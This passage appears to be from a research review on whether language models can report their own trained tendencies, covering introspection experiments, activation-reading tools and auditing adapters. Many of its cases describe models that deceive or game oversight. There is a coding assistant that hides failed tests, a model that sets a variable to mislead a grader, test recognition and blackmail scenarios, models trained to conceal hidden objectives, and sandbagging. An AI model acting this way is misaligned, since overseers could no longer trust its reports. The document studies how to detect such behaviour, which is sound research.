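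The models in the last row could store preferences in some fairly early layers, yet their reports were worse than chance. Atkinson and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model can hold one version of a preference in its early layers that supports accurate reports and another in its later layers that doesn't. If so, changing later layers may make reports less accurate even when training can also change earlier ones.

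Research on ordinary facts shows why order matters. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" without writing out any steps, a model has to identify John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, point out that this fails if the fact about the song is stored in layer 20 and the fact about the marriage in layer 10. The model would identify Lennon only after it had passed layer 10.

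Balesni and colleagues taught a Llama model invented facts, forcing the ones it needed first into its lower layers and the ones it needed second into higher layers. Even with the facts in the correct order, its answers stayed close to chance when it couldn't write out its reasoning.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason, based on a small eight-layer model, in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. The model's lower layers found the intermediate answer correctly. For facts the model had seen only individually, its upper layers had learned to output a finished answer but not to reason from an intermediate one. Sharing parameters between the upper and lower halves greatly improved its performance. These experiments concern facts rather than drives, but by analogy, a drive might need to be in a suitable place and in a form the reporting process has learned to use before the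 model can report it.

Written reasoning offers a way around the problem, because each word the model writes is fed back in at its first layer. Atkinson and colleagues trained the 32B model without reasoning but let it reason when they tested its checkpoints. Faithfulness stayed comparatively high throughout, without the pronounced early collapse. This was a single run with no estimate of its uncertainty. If the result replicates, the gap may matter much less for models that reason before they answer. The reasoning would also be worth reading, since a model could imagine a few purchases, note what it would buy and infer its weights from those choices. The coding assistant might do the same with imaginary releases.

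### Whether choices and reports have a common source

If accurate reports depend on a preference being somewhere that choosing and reporting can both use it, the same parts of a faithful model should drive its choices and its reports. Atkinson and colleagues tested this by training pairs of very small adapters, each pair on a single character that the model had never seen. They trained one adapter on top of the frozen model from checkpoint 1000 and the other on top of the frozen model from checkpoint 3000, using the same data and settings.

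The researchers then turned each small adapter up gradually from zero to full strength and estimated how much each of its parts contributed to the change in the model's output. They did this once for choices, giving a list of scores $a_{\text{choice}}$, and once for reports, giving $a_{\text{report}}$. *Attribution similarity* is the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\frac{a_{\text{choice}} \cdot a_{\text{report}}}{\lVert a_{\text{choice}} \rVert \, \lVert a_{\text{report}} \rVert}.$$

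The 32 faithful models averaged 0.34, and the 32 unfaithful models averaged 0.08. In faithful models, reports and choices both depended most on parts of the model at layer 38. In unfaithful models, reports still depended most on layer 38, but choices depended most on layer 49. The unfaithful models' reports seem to have relied on a layer where training hadn't put the preference.

These scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them by switching on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of its effect on the other task returned. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than unfaithful ones to restore the same share of the effect. This is good evidence of grounding, because it ties the report to the parts of the model that produce the choice.

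Attribution similarity can't yet reliably show whether an individual model's self-reports are faithful. The faithful and unfaithful groups' scores overlap, with standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.10 respectively. If both were roughly normal, a randomly chosen faithful model would outscore a randomly chosen unfaithful one about 82% of the time. Within the single model from checkpoint 1000, attribution similarity correlated only weakly (0.197) with how faithfully the model reported each of its 100 characters. The researchers note that a faithful adapter with a low score might be getting its answers right by some ungrounded route.

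### Strength, access and coherence

At checkpoint 1000 the model already had strong preferences but could not report them. By checkpoint 3000 its choices had improved modestly and its reports had become accurate, which is best explained by a change in where it stored the preferences. A model can therefore have coherent preferences that it cannot access, so it may fail to report a drive that is already fully active.

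Someone who thinks models can report only goals might object that the preferences did consolidate between the checkpoints. The correlation between the targets and the behavioural weights rose only from 0.82 to 0.92, but the share of variation in the weights that the targets left unexplained (one minus the squared correlation) fell from about 33% to 15%. Perhaps reports become accurate only once a preference is very consistent.

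The pairs of small adapters address this best. Every adapter had a decision performance of at least 0.9, but in each pair, one adapter's faithfulness was below 0.3 and the other's was above 0.9. This shows that two models can act on the same preference almost equally well while only one of them can describe it. The pairs can't show how common such a split is, because the researchers selected them for meeting these conditions.

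The faithful models didn't need a general goal to describe their preferences, either. The 100 characters had unrelated random weights, so nothing in the training data linked Samsa's preferences about washing machines to Macbeth's about condos. Each preference applies only when its character is shopping, so it is much more like an unconsolidated drive than an explicit goal. By checkpoint 3000 the model could describe these preferences well on average, though nobody tested whether it had linked the characters' preferences despite having no reason to in the data.

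This counts against the claim that candid questioning finds only drives that are already partly coherent, but it doesn't mean that questioning finds drives early. A developer who fine-tunes a model briefly might stop after the new behaviour appears but before the model reports it accurately. Training could also end too soon for accurate reports if a model picks up a drive in the last stage of a long run.

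A reporting aid may shorten the gap. Kutsyk and Zieliński saved five checkpoints of a model while it learned to switch to French after a trigger. They scored the behaviour by how much more French the model's replies contained with the trigger than without it, so a model that always switches with the trigger and never without it scores 1. At each checkpoint, they trained a new reporting adapter, which keeps activations linked to the trained behaviour present while the model answers questions about itself.

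Up to step 100, the behaviour scored at most 0.26, and at most 8% of questions got a correct description of it. From step 120, the behaviour scored at least 0.70, and more than half the questions got a correct description. Correct reports therefore increased along with the behaviour, without a long delay. This fits the idea that a model contains usable information about a behaviour as soon as the behaviour exists, but is slow to gain access to it without help. However, the adapter was built with the help of the training data, and the test couldn't have detected a delay of less than 20 steps. Switching to French is also much simpler to describe than five numerical weights.

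### How general the delay is

The long delay within a training run appeared only in Qwen and may be peculiar to it. When Atkinson and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 4 models in 15 configurations, faithfulness either rose with decision performance or stayed low. Some runs of the 31B model reached at least 0.9 on decision performance and 0.8 on faithfulness. In every other run that learned to choose well, faithfulness was 0.3 or less. The faithful 31B adapter they examined stored its preferences early, as Qwen's had, so the evidence for storage location covers two model families.

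In some Gemma configurations, the model learned the behaviour but never became able to report it, so an engineer couldn't assume that a few thousand more training steps would make its self-reports accurate. The main Qwen result probably overstates how reliably models gain this ability, because the researchers chose its settings from 15 random draws partly for faithfulness.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini may have had a shorter gap, or a partial one. They reached a correlation of about 0.5 after three passes through 5,000 examples, or 15,000 in total. The Qwen model had seen about 32,000 by checkpoint 1000, assuming 32 examples per step and checkpoints numbered by training step. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning works, and nobody measured the GPT models partway through training.

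All of these experiments used simple preferences that combine by addition. The preferences were those of fictional characters, and the models had no incentive to hide them. The Qwen and Gemma experiments trained adapters, not whole models. A company that trains all of a model's parameters on a huge mixture of data might find that drives settle in different layers or move between layers at a different rate.

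### What a test with a misaligned drive would need

Researchers could adapt this method to the coding assistant. They would choose five features of a conversation, such as a deadline, a claim of authority, the number of failed tests, the programming language and whether the user is polite. For each copy of the model, they would draw five weights at random and create training examples in which the summary leaves out failed tests with probability

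$$P(\text{omit}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_i w_i f_i)}},$$

where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $b$ sets how often omissions happen overall. Some copies would hide failures near deadlines, and others would hide them only when there was plenty of time. General knowledge about dishonest assistants couldn't tell a copy which kind it was.

At every checkpoint, the researchers would estimate the weights from the summaries and ask the model to report them in a new conversation. They would also need to measure whether the drive had spread, which the shopping experiments did not do. They could test whether the model withholds bad news in tasks unrelated to code, and whether it gives up something else to do so. If reports became accurate before the drive spread, asking would be useful for early detection. If they became accurate only afterwards, the pessimists would be right about timing,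 even if the reason was storage rather than coherence.

A copy with a harmful habit might know its weights but deny them because developers have trained it to describe itself as honest. To test this, researchers could train a matched copy with the same weights but a harmless habit, such as putting the summary in bullet points. If that copy reported its weights and the harmful one didn't, unwillingness would be a more likely explanation, although the two habits might also end up in different layers. Removing the adapter layer by layer would help to check whether they had.

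Researchers could also ask the same question about a character, as in the shopping experiments, or about a typical assistant. *Strangers to Themselves* reports that models describe less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about a generic agent. A general belief about assistants could produce a higher figure for the generic agent, so this comparison would be informative only with the same random weights.

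Researchers could run a simpler version of this experiment on one of Kutsyk and Zieliński's models, which replicates Dubiński and colleagues' study of poisoned fish recipes. Kutsyk and Zieliński tracked reports across checkpoints only for the French habit, but researchers could use the fish model to find when poisoned recipes, harmful advice on other subjects and accurate self-reports first appear. They would need more than one dataset, because Weckauff and colleagues found that harmful models described themselves very differently depending on the subject of their training.

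Researchers should keep testing the model's self-reports while they train the habit away. Vaugrante and colleagues report that models' descriptions of their own misalignment changed along with their measured harmfulness from one stage of fine-tuning to the next. Testing checkpoints within a stage would show whether the self-reports change before, after or at the same time as the behavior. If the coding assistant stopped admitting that it hides test failures but kept hiding them for another thousand training steps, a developer relying on its self-reports would stop the retraining too soon.

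## What is represented inside a model and what the model can say

An engineer who can read the coding assistant's activations doesn't have to rely on its answers. She can check whether the activations contain information about the deadline habit, whether some tool can turn that information into words, and whether the assistant can do so itself. Each of these is usually harder to establish than the one before, and evidence for one doesn't guarantee the next.

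### Information that is present but goes unsaid

In concept injection experiments, Lindsey added the vector for a known concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. When he injected "ocean", one model answered that it detected nothing, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injected concept shaped the model's answer even though the model denied detecting it.

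The same thing happens without injection. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage written in the past tense and asked for the next word. The model's choice fitted the tense, but "past" was not among the concepts it was ready to put into words. When they asked when the events took place, "past" appeared among those concepts as the model read the same passage. The information guided the model's behaviour in both cases, but the question affected whether it was available to report.

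Finding information in a model's activations therefore proves little by itself. Researchers often look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, but a probe can recover information that the model never uses. If a probe separated the coding assistant's deadline conversations from the rest, it might only be detecting that somebody had mentioned a deadline.

### Turning an activation into text

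Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that reads activations without being told what to look for. It works as follows:

1. The model under study reads a text, and the researchers record its activations $h$ at one token in one layer.
2. A *verbalizer*, which starts as a copy of that model, receives $h$ in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description $z$.
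3. A *reconstructor*, which starts as a copy of the model's lower layers, reads only $z$ and produces an estimate $\hat h$ of the original activations.
4. Training adjusts both to make $\hat h$ closer to $h$. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with more reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

The researchers measure success by the share of variation in the activations that survives the trip through text,

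$$1 - \frac{\operatorname{mean}\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\operatorname{mean}\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their verbalizers reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score well without being readable or true, so the two modules could have developed a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both modules on ordinary summaries of text. To check for a code, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the words.

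Verbalizers still get many details wrong. Given a text about Korean historical records, one named a particular source that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they have no such check for a claim about what the model believes.

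### What the descriptions exposed

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the verbalizer's descriptions presented the user as a Russian speaker even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language, and they later found such examples.

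This is a good real example of an unconsolidated drive. No one planted it, it affected only some conversations, and it had no apparent connection to a goal. But the researchers already had transcripts of the strange answers, so the tool helped them explain the drive rather than discover it.

In another case, developers told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. According to the descriptions, this variable was a trick to mislead the grader, but the model's output never mentioned that.

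The researchers had causal evidence for a related case. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number after a system prompt that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, turned both versions back into activations with the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference. It gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector, so the descriptions had probably captured something the model was using.

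The tool also found signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests as tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. But an outside tool can miss something the model says plainly. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model voiced suspicion in more transcripts than the tool flagged. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, though the tool often found no sign of suspicion even in tokens right next to an open statement of it.

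Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the verbalizer could help AI agents audit a model with a hidden objective. The model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, had learned from documents about an invented research paper that reward models (the programs that score answers during training) share 52 biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. Agents with the verbalizer could work out that the model was exploiting known biases, even without access to its training data.

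However, the verbalizer didn't significantly increase the number of individual habits they found. It mostly helped them connect a habit they had already seen, such as adding chocolate, to the idea behind it. If other models are similar, reading activations will work better for drives that share an idea than for unconnected ones like the coding assistant's. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained traces of the documents about the invented paper. Giving it activations from an unaltered model would show how much of its description came from the activations.

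Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for using the verbalizer instead of asking the model. A model answering a question can draw new conclusions from the whole conversation, whereas the verbalizer receives only a single activation. The model's answer also depends on its honesty, while training rewards the verbalizer for including whatever helps reconstruct the activation. The verbalizer could therefore help researchers tell whether a model that doesn't report something lacks access to it or is withholding it, provided that they can distinguish the verbalizer's accurate claims from its invented ones.

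### Asking about a concept placed inside the model

Concept injection lets researchers ask a model about its internal state when they already know the right answer. Lindsey chose 50 words and recorded a model's activations when it was prompted with "Tell me about" followed by each word. He subtracted the model's average activations for other words to get a vector for each one. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added one of these vectors to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. To succeed, the model had to report a thought before mentioning the word, identify the concept, and stay coherent.

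Claude Opus 4.1's success rate was about 20% at best. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, but some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals gave many false alarms.

A correct detection is therefore much more informative than a denial. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true rate is probably below 3%, so a correct detection is at least about seven times as likely with an injection as a false alarm is without one. A denial barely changes the odds. Suppose that an injection is as likely as not and that every failure is a denial. After hearing a denial, the probability of an injection is still

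$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 1} \approx 44\%.$$

The model also had to be told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two answers in 50 suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept. An engineer who doesn't know which drive she is looking for can't ask a much more specific question.

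Another experiment shows how a sincere report can be wrong. Lindsey asked a model for the word a sentence brought to mind, but put an unrelated word, such as "bread", in its answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread into its activations on the earlier sentence, the model more often said it had meant the word and invented a reason. Its answer evidently depended on those earlier activations, which he had altered. The injection changed the model's answer most at a different layer from the one where the model best detected injected thoughts, so recognizing its own words and detecting injected thoughts probably depend on different mechanisms.

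Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that the yes-or-no question doesn't show whether a Llama model with 8 billion weights has detected an injected concept. Injection made the model more inclined to answer yes, but it had the same effect on unrelated questions like "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the increases for the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999. Lindsey had run a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no general shift towards yes.

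Hahami and colleagues therefore injected a concept into one of several sentences and asked the model which one, so that a bias towards yes couldn't help. With five sentences, where chance is 20%, a Llama model with 1 billion weights did no better than chance, but models with 3 and 8 billion reached about 65% and 88%. These scores are for the best injection layer and strength. With ten sentences, where chance is 10%, the 8-billion model averaged only 16.8% across all settings. Training on the task improved accuracy, most of all for the smallest model. But a model could succeed by attending to whichever sentence had unusual activations, without identifying the concept.

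In all these tests, the injected concept is active while the model reads the question or the text the question is about. An unconsolidated drive may be inactive during a neutral question, so even a model that always detected injected concepts might have nothing to report. Most of the injected concepts are simple nouns, whereas a drive links a situation to an action. Lindsey leaves open whether models could detect representations of preferences or behavioural tendencies.

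### The part of the activations a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic took their idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, most of the brain's processing is automatic and inaccessible, but a small selection of information enters a shared workspace, where it becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning. The team looked for something similar in Claude. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the study evolved partly in response to their queries.

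To find what a model could put into words, the researchers built a *Jacobian lens*. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in the activations would change the final layer at the same token $t$ and at later tokens $t'$, then averaged over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

The model already has a matrix $W$ that converts the final layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Apart from a rescaling step, $W J_\ell h$ scores each token by how strongly the activation $h$ tends to make the model say it, now or later. Averaging over many texts picks out what the model could say in general, rather than what it is about to say in one conversation.

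Each token has its own vector in this lens, and only about 25 are usually active at once. Gurnee and colleagues call combinations of so few vectors the *J-space*. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations and has workspace-like content only in the middle layers. Most of the model's processing, including much of its handling of grammar, happens outside it.

The J-space largely controls what the model reports, though it typically held only 6 to 7% of the variation in a concept's vector. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and tried to replace its choice with another. Swapping only the J-space parts of the two concepts' vectors put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the vectors did so in 5%.

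### Whether habits stay outside

Automatic tasks often bypass the J-space, so an intervention there can change what a model reports without changing what it does. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

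A model could likewise leave out failed tests by habit, without the habit ever entering the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this might happen with a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour. However, asking about information the model uses automatically can sometimes bring it into the J-space. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke them in the right places, though no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for a line's length, numbers did appear and the model answered correctly. The line was still in the conversation, so the model could count it. But if an engineer asks about deadlines in a new conversation, the assistant has no doctored summary to examine.

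The closest evidence comes from two models with planted tendencies. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. As it began to answer ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick", even when there were no tests to cheat on. The lens showed no such signal on prompts unrelated to code. The other model had the hidden objective of exploiting reward models' biases, and the lens showed "reward" and "bias" even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?"

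This contrast fits the view that models can report only goals. The narrower tendency left a trace only in its own context, while the one organised around a general idea left a trace everywhere. But with only one model of each kind, the difference could have other causes. Both models had also trained on documents that described the misconduct. In the first model, the suspicious words appeared after that stage but before it had practised cheating on coding tasks, so they may have come from the documents. A model that learned a habit only from examples would be a better test, because its training would not have supplied a description.

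The lens can also reveal a tendency in a model without a planted drive. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of a test scenario, but it did in 13 of 180 runs when the researchers removed the vectors for words such as "fictional" and "simulation". Recognizing the test had made the model less likely to attempt blackmail, a tendency its ordinary answers didn't reveal. Even with the vectors removed, it refused on ethical grounds in most runs.

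The lens would have trouble describing the coding assistant's habit even if the habit entered the J-space, because the lens lists single tokens without showing how they relate. An engineer who saw "deadline", "tests" and "hide" couldn't tell whether the assistant hides tests near deadlines or worries that the user will hide them.

Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. When they then tested the model without interruptions, its dishonesty score on a set of cases where an agent had fabricated a software bug had fallen from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the vectors for ethical words that the training had strengthened raised the score again to 0.22. Training a model in what to say about its conduct can therefore change that conduct. This is useful for correcting a drive, but engineers who train an assistant on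 its own self-reports may alter the habit they are trying to observe.

### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues argued that models have privileged access to themselves, meaning knowledge that an outsider lacks. They trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained other models to predict the first models' behaviour. The first models made better predictions.

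Song and colleagues objected in 2025, in a separate paper from their one on defining introspection. They argued that a model is better at predicting any model that resembles it, and that it resembles itself most of all. If $s$ is the similarity between two models and $f(s)$ is the accuracy that similarity alone would predict, privileged access requires

$$\text{accuracy in predicting itself} > f(1).$$

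They found no such extra advantage. Lindsey concludes from both sets of results that models predict themselves better than they predict others because each can use its own learned abstractions. He says this doesn't show any awareness of their internal processing, and he prefers to call it self-modelling.

Song's objection is strong against the general claim, but an engineer only needs to know whether training gave the coding assistant usable information about its deadline habit. She could compare the assistant with a nearly identical copy that lacks the habit. If both predict the assistant's summaries equally well, the assistant's predictions contain no special information about the habit. If the assistant does better, training has given it some usable information that the copy lacks, whether or not this counts as introspection.

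### Reports that bypass the state they describe

Even a report that changes at the right time may have the wrong cause. In 2025, Morris and Plunkett called this problem *causal bypassing*. Researchers alter a model's internal state and its report changes to match, but the alteration may have affected the report by another route. If $I$ is the intervention, $S$ the state and $R$ the report, the experiment is meant to test the path

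$$I \rightarrow S \rightarrow R,$$

but the same result could come from $I \rightarrow R$.

The 8-billion-weight Llama model is a clear case of bypassing, because the injection made "yes" more likely whatever the question. Its apparent detections therefore didn't depend on noticing a concept. Bypassing is harder to rule out when a model names the concept. Lindsey accepts that it is unsurprising for a model to talk about the injected concept once it has reported a thought, since steered models tend to do that anyway. The detection is better evidence, because injecting "ocean" wouldn't obviously make a model say "yes, I notice something".

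One way to test for bypassing is to hold $S$ fixed while applying $I$. Gurnee and colleagues did something similar. Injecting the part of a concept outside the J-space had a small effect on the model's reports, which almost vanished when they kept the concept's J-space coordinates at their normal values. This shows that the reports depended on the J-space, but not that the model recognised the concept as part of its own state.

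Fine-tuning is also an intervention, and it could separately give the coding assistant a deadline habit and a tendency to say that its summaries are incomplete. Weckauff and colleagues found nearly orthogonal directions for conduct and self-assessment, which is consistent with this possibility. The shopping experiments by Atkinson and colleagues give some evidence against it for faithful models, whose choices and reports relied on many of the same parts.

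The engineer could find the activations that make the assistant leave out failed tests, suppress only those, and repeat the question. This would be more conclusive than training the habit away and asking again, because the new training could also change the admission by a separate route. If, with those activations suppressed, the assistant reports every failure but still says that it hides them near deadlines, its admission doesn't depend on the process that produced the habit. The admission would have been true before the change, but the engineer couldn't use it to find out when the habit had gone.

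## Training models to report their own behaviour

The engineer could also train the coding assistant to answer questions about itself. Researchers designed introspection adapters to get a model to report habits it doesn't normally mention, whether it lacks access to them or isn't candid about them. Self-report fine-tuning and OpenAI's "confessions" aim only to make the model more honest.

### One adapter for many altered models

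Training requires correct answers, and nobody has those for a habit that nobody has noticed. Researchers get around this by planting habits. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), by Avichal Goel and colleagues, describes an early version of the method. They fine-tune copies of a model in known ways, then train one adapter that makes each copy describe how it changed. Both steps only add numbers to the original weights $W$, so the order makes no difference. For a fine-tuning change $\delta$ and a reporting adapter $A$,

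$$(W + \delta) + A = (W + A) + \delta.$$

On the left, the adapter lets an altered model describe itself. On the right, $W + A$ is an interpreter that describes a change researchers give it. Goel and colleagues built the interpreter from the original model because they think a model already partly understands changes to its own weights.

Their adapter did not generalise well to habits that came from other kinds of fine-tuning. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used larger models and far more varied habits. Their method works as follows:

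1. Fine-tune many copies of one model, usually Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, so that each copy has a known habit. The full collection has 682 copies in eight categories. One copy mentions tidal pools whatever the subject, and another plays down fire risks.
2. Write a first-person description of each habit, to serve as the correct answer to general questions such as "Are there any specific peculiarities that might impact your response behavior?"
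3. Freeze the copies and train a single shared adapter that makes each copy give its own description.
4. Train the adapter further to prefer accurate reports to invented ones.
5. Attach the adapter to an unfamiliar model made from the same original, and ask it the same kind of question.

In step 3, the loss for an adapter $A$ is

$$-\operatorname{mean}\,\log p_{M + \Delta_i + A}(y \mid x),$$

where $M$ is the original model, $\Delta_i$ is the change that planted habit $i$, $x$ is a question and $y$ is the correct description. The loss is high whenever a copy gives its own description a low probability. If the tidal-pool copy says that it plays down fire risks, it has described a different copy correctly and still does badly. The adapter is the same for every copy, and so are the general questions, so only the copy's own weights can determine which description it should give.

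In step 4, the researchers hold back a tenth of the habits and collect the adapter's answers about them. Another model scores each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers then pair answers that scored at least 7 with answers that scored at least two points lower, and pair true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated habits. Training makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Under the scoring guide, an invented habit gets 1 or 2, which is lower than the 3 or 4 for a bland claim such as "I try to be helpful".

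### Habits that resemble unconsolidated drives

Three of the eight categories resemble the coding assistant's habits. Copies in the *heuristic* category learned a crude rule for one kind of decision, such as always choosing the database that covers the most years. *Rare-habit* copies learned from 10,000 examples, only 6 to 15% of which showed the habit, such as opening with a made-up time of day and imaginary weather. *Triggered* copies showed their habit only in response to a cue; one introduced errors when a user asked it to fix spelling. To stop these copies from reacting to any odd cue, the researchers added 1,000 examples in which a different cue got an ordinary answer.

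Shenoy and colleagues tested adapters on habits they had kept out of training. They measured the *verbalization rate*, which is the share of answers that correctly describe the planted behaviour. For a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, the rate across five categories, including heuristics and triggers, was 77.3% with an adapter and less than 10% without one. An adapter trained on seven categories, including all three above, reached 64.4%, compared with 20.5% for adapters trained on just one.

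These are averages over easy and hard categories. If the five categories counted equally, an adapter could fail completely on triggered habits and still average 77.3% by scoring about 97% on the other four. The averages are good evidence that adapters help with narrow habits in general, but weaker evidence that they help with any particular kind.

The tests were also easier in some ways than the engineer's problem. Questions about heuristics described the task, giving context that she would have to guess. The judge accepted answers that named the right kind of behaviour but got details wrong. For example, it would accept "I sandbag on math problems" from a model that deliberately did badly only on number theory. A triggered copy might therefore pass without naming its trigger accurately.

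Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the released adapter on three of Shenoy's triggered habits, asking 100 questions five times each. For two habits, inserting French phrases and answering in the style of a computer terminal, the adapter described the habit correctly at least once for every question. For the third, phrasing replies as requests for cooperation, it did so for almost none. Both of the habits it could describe were in the training set according to their reconstruction of the default training split, though they couldn't confirm that the released adapter used this split. When they trained the French habit into a model again with different fine-tuning settings, the adapter went from describing it almost perfectly to almost never describing it correctly. An engineer can't easily know beforehand whether her model's habit is similar to those the adapter can describe.

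### Models trained not to confess

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide a harder test in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 troubling behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess when asked. In one behaviour, which is almost the same as the coding assistant's flattery, the model gives uniformly positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else.

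An AI agent investigates each model by chatting with it and using an auditing tool, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with Shenoy's introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internals. When the researchers questioned the models directly with the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models gave at least one correct description of their hidden behaviour.

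The adapter therefore works on models that have learned not to disclose their behaviour, and on behaviours unlike those in its training. But it beats the next-best tool by only six points, and that tool relies on skilful questioning without reading the model's activations.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that models trained on documents describing a behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it. The coding assistant learned its habits from rewarded conduct rather than from written descriptions, so it is more like the models that were harder to audit.

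In another test, Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned nine models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher and to behave normally otherwise. With the adapter, 7 to 28% of a model's answers correctly described the behaviour. When another model condensed 100 answers into a list of the five most likely behaviours, the list included the right one 57.8% of the time. The models reported complying with harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues note that the cipher's name appeared only in users' messages, which the models never learned to write, a gap that resembles the reversal curse.

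### A model that reported its habits but not its goal

The *reward-model sycophant* is a Llama 3.3 version of the model that exploits the biases of reward models, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. It has 52 such habits, all serving the hidden aim of getting a high score. It did the opposite of what the pessimistic argument predicts. If coherence makes a drive reportable, as that argument holds, this aim should be the easiest for the model to report.

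When Shenoy and colleagues asked the model 100 general questions, it reported two of the habits without the adapter and 16 with the adapter. Even with the adapter, it never reported trying to get high scores from reward models. In a summary of the work, Shenoy and colleagues wrote that the adapter brought out the symptoms but missed the less salient core objective.

This is strong evidence against the claim that models can report only goals. But it comes from one model, whose goal might have stayed hidden for several reasons even if goals are no harder to report than habits.

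First, every description in the adapter's training set was of a single copy's planted behaviour, usually one concrete act, and none named an aim that tied dozens of acts together. Adapters do seem to copy the form of their training answers. When Shenoy and colleagues tested two models that underperformed on purpose, the adapter typically reported that the model would get some subject wrong "unless a password is included", which matched the form of the training examples but not what these models did. The adapter had also learned to report one habit per model, yet its answers about the sycophant named 16 between them. Those reports went beyond the training format, but they may not have gone far enough to describe a goal.

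Concealment is another possible cause. In its last stage of training, the sycophant learned not to disclose what it was doing. If that training suppressed talk of the objective more strongly than talk of chocolate, the sycophant left out the goal because it had learned to hide it, even though it could access it. However, the adapter often overcame similar training in the AuditBench models.

The model had also read documents describing the biases, so it might have been recalling what it read. It had practised 15 of the 16 habits it reported. If the split was the same as in the Claude version of this model, it had practised 47 habits and only read about five. It would then have reported 32% of the first group and 20% of the second, but with only five habits in the second group, this difference is not meaningful. However, the documents were about reward models and their biases, so if the model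 was only recalling them, one would expect its answers to mention reward models too.

The model probably had information about the goal to report. In the Claude version, Gurnee's team found "reward" and "bias" among the active concepts even during simple arithmetic. To find out what blocked the report, researchers could train an adapter on some copies with a general goal, using descriptions that name the goal. They could also attach the existing adapter to the sycophant as it was before the concealment stage. If the model reported the goal as readily as the habits in either test, the training would explain why it had reported only the habits before. The 16 reported habits would still show that a model can describe parts of its conduct without naming what unites them.

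### Whether the model already had access

An adapter changes the model, so a correct report could mean that the adapter supplied the ability to report. Shenoy and colleagues think it mostly brings out an ability the model already has. Their best evidence is that a very small adapter can still work. The standard adapter for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model has rank 16 and changes every layer, but a rank-1 adapter in a single layer did 68.9% as well. Even one constant vector, added at layer 20, made correct reports 2.38 times as common as without any adapter.

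A constant vector is the same for every copy, so it can't contain their different habits. It can only make a model more likely to report its habits, and the content of the report must come from the model. But unaided reports were rare (under 10% in the researchers' other Qwen tests), so 2.38 times as many would still leave most answers wrong.

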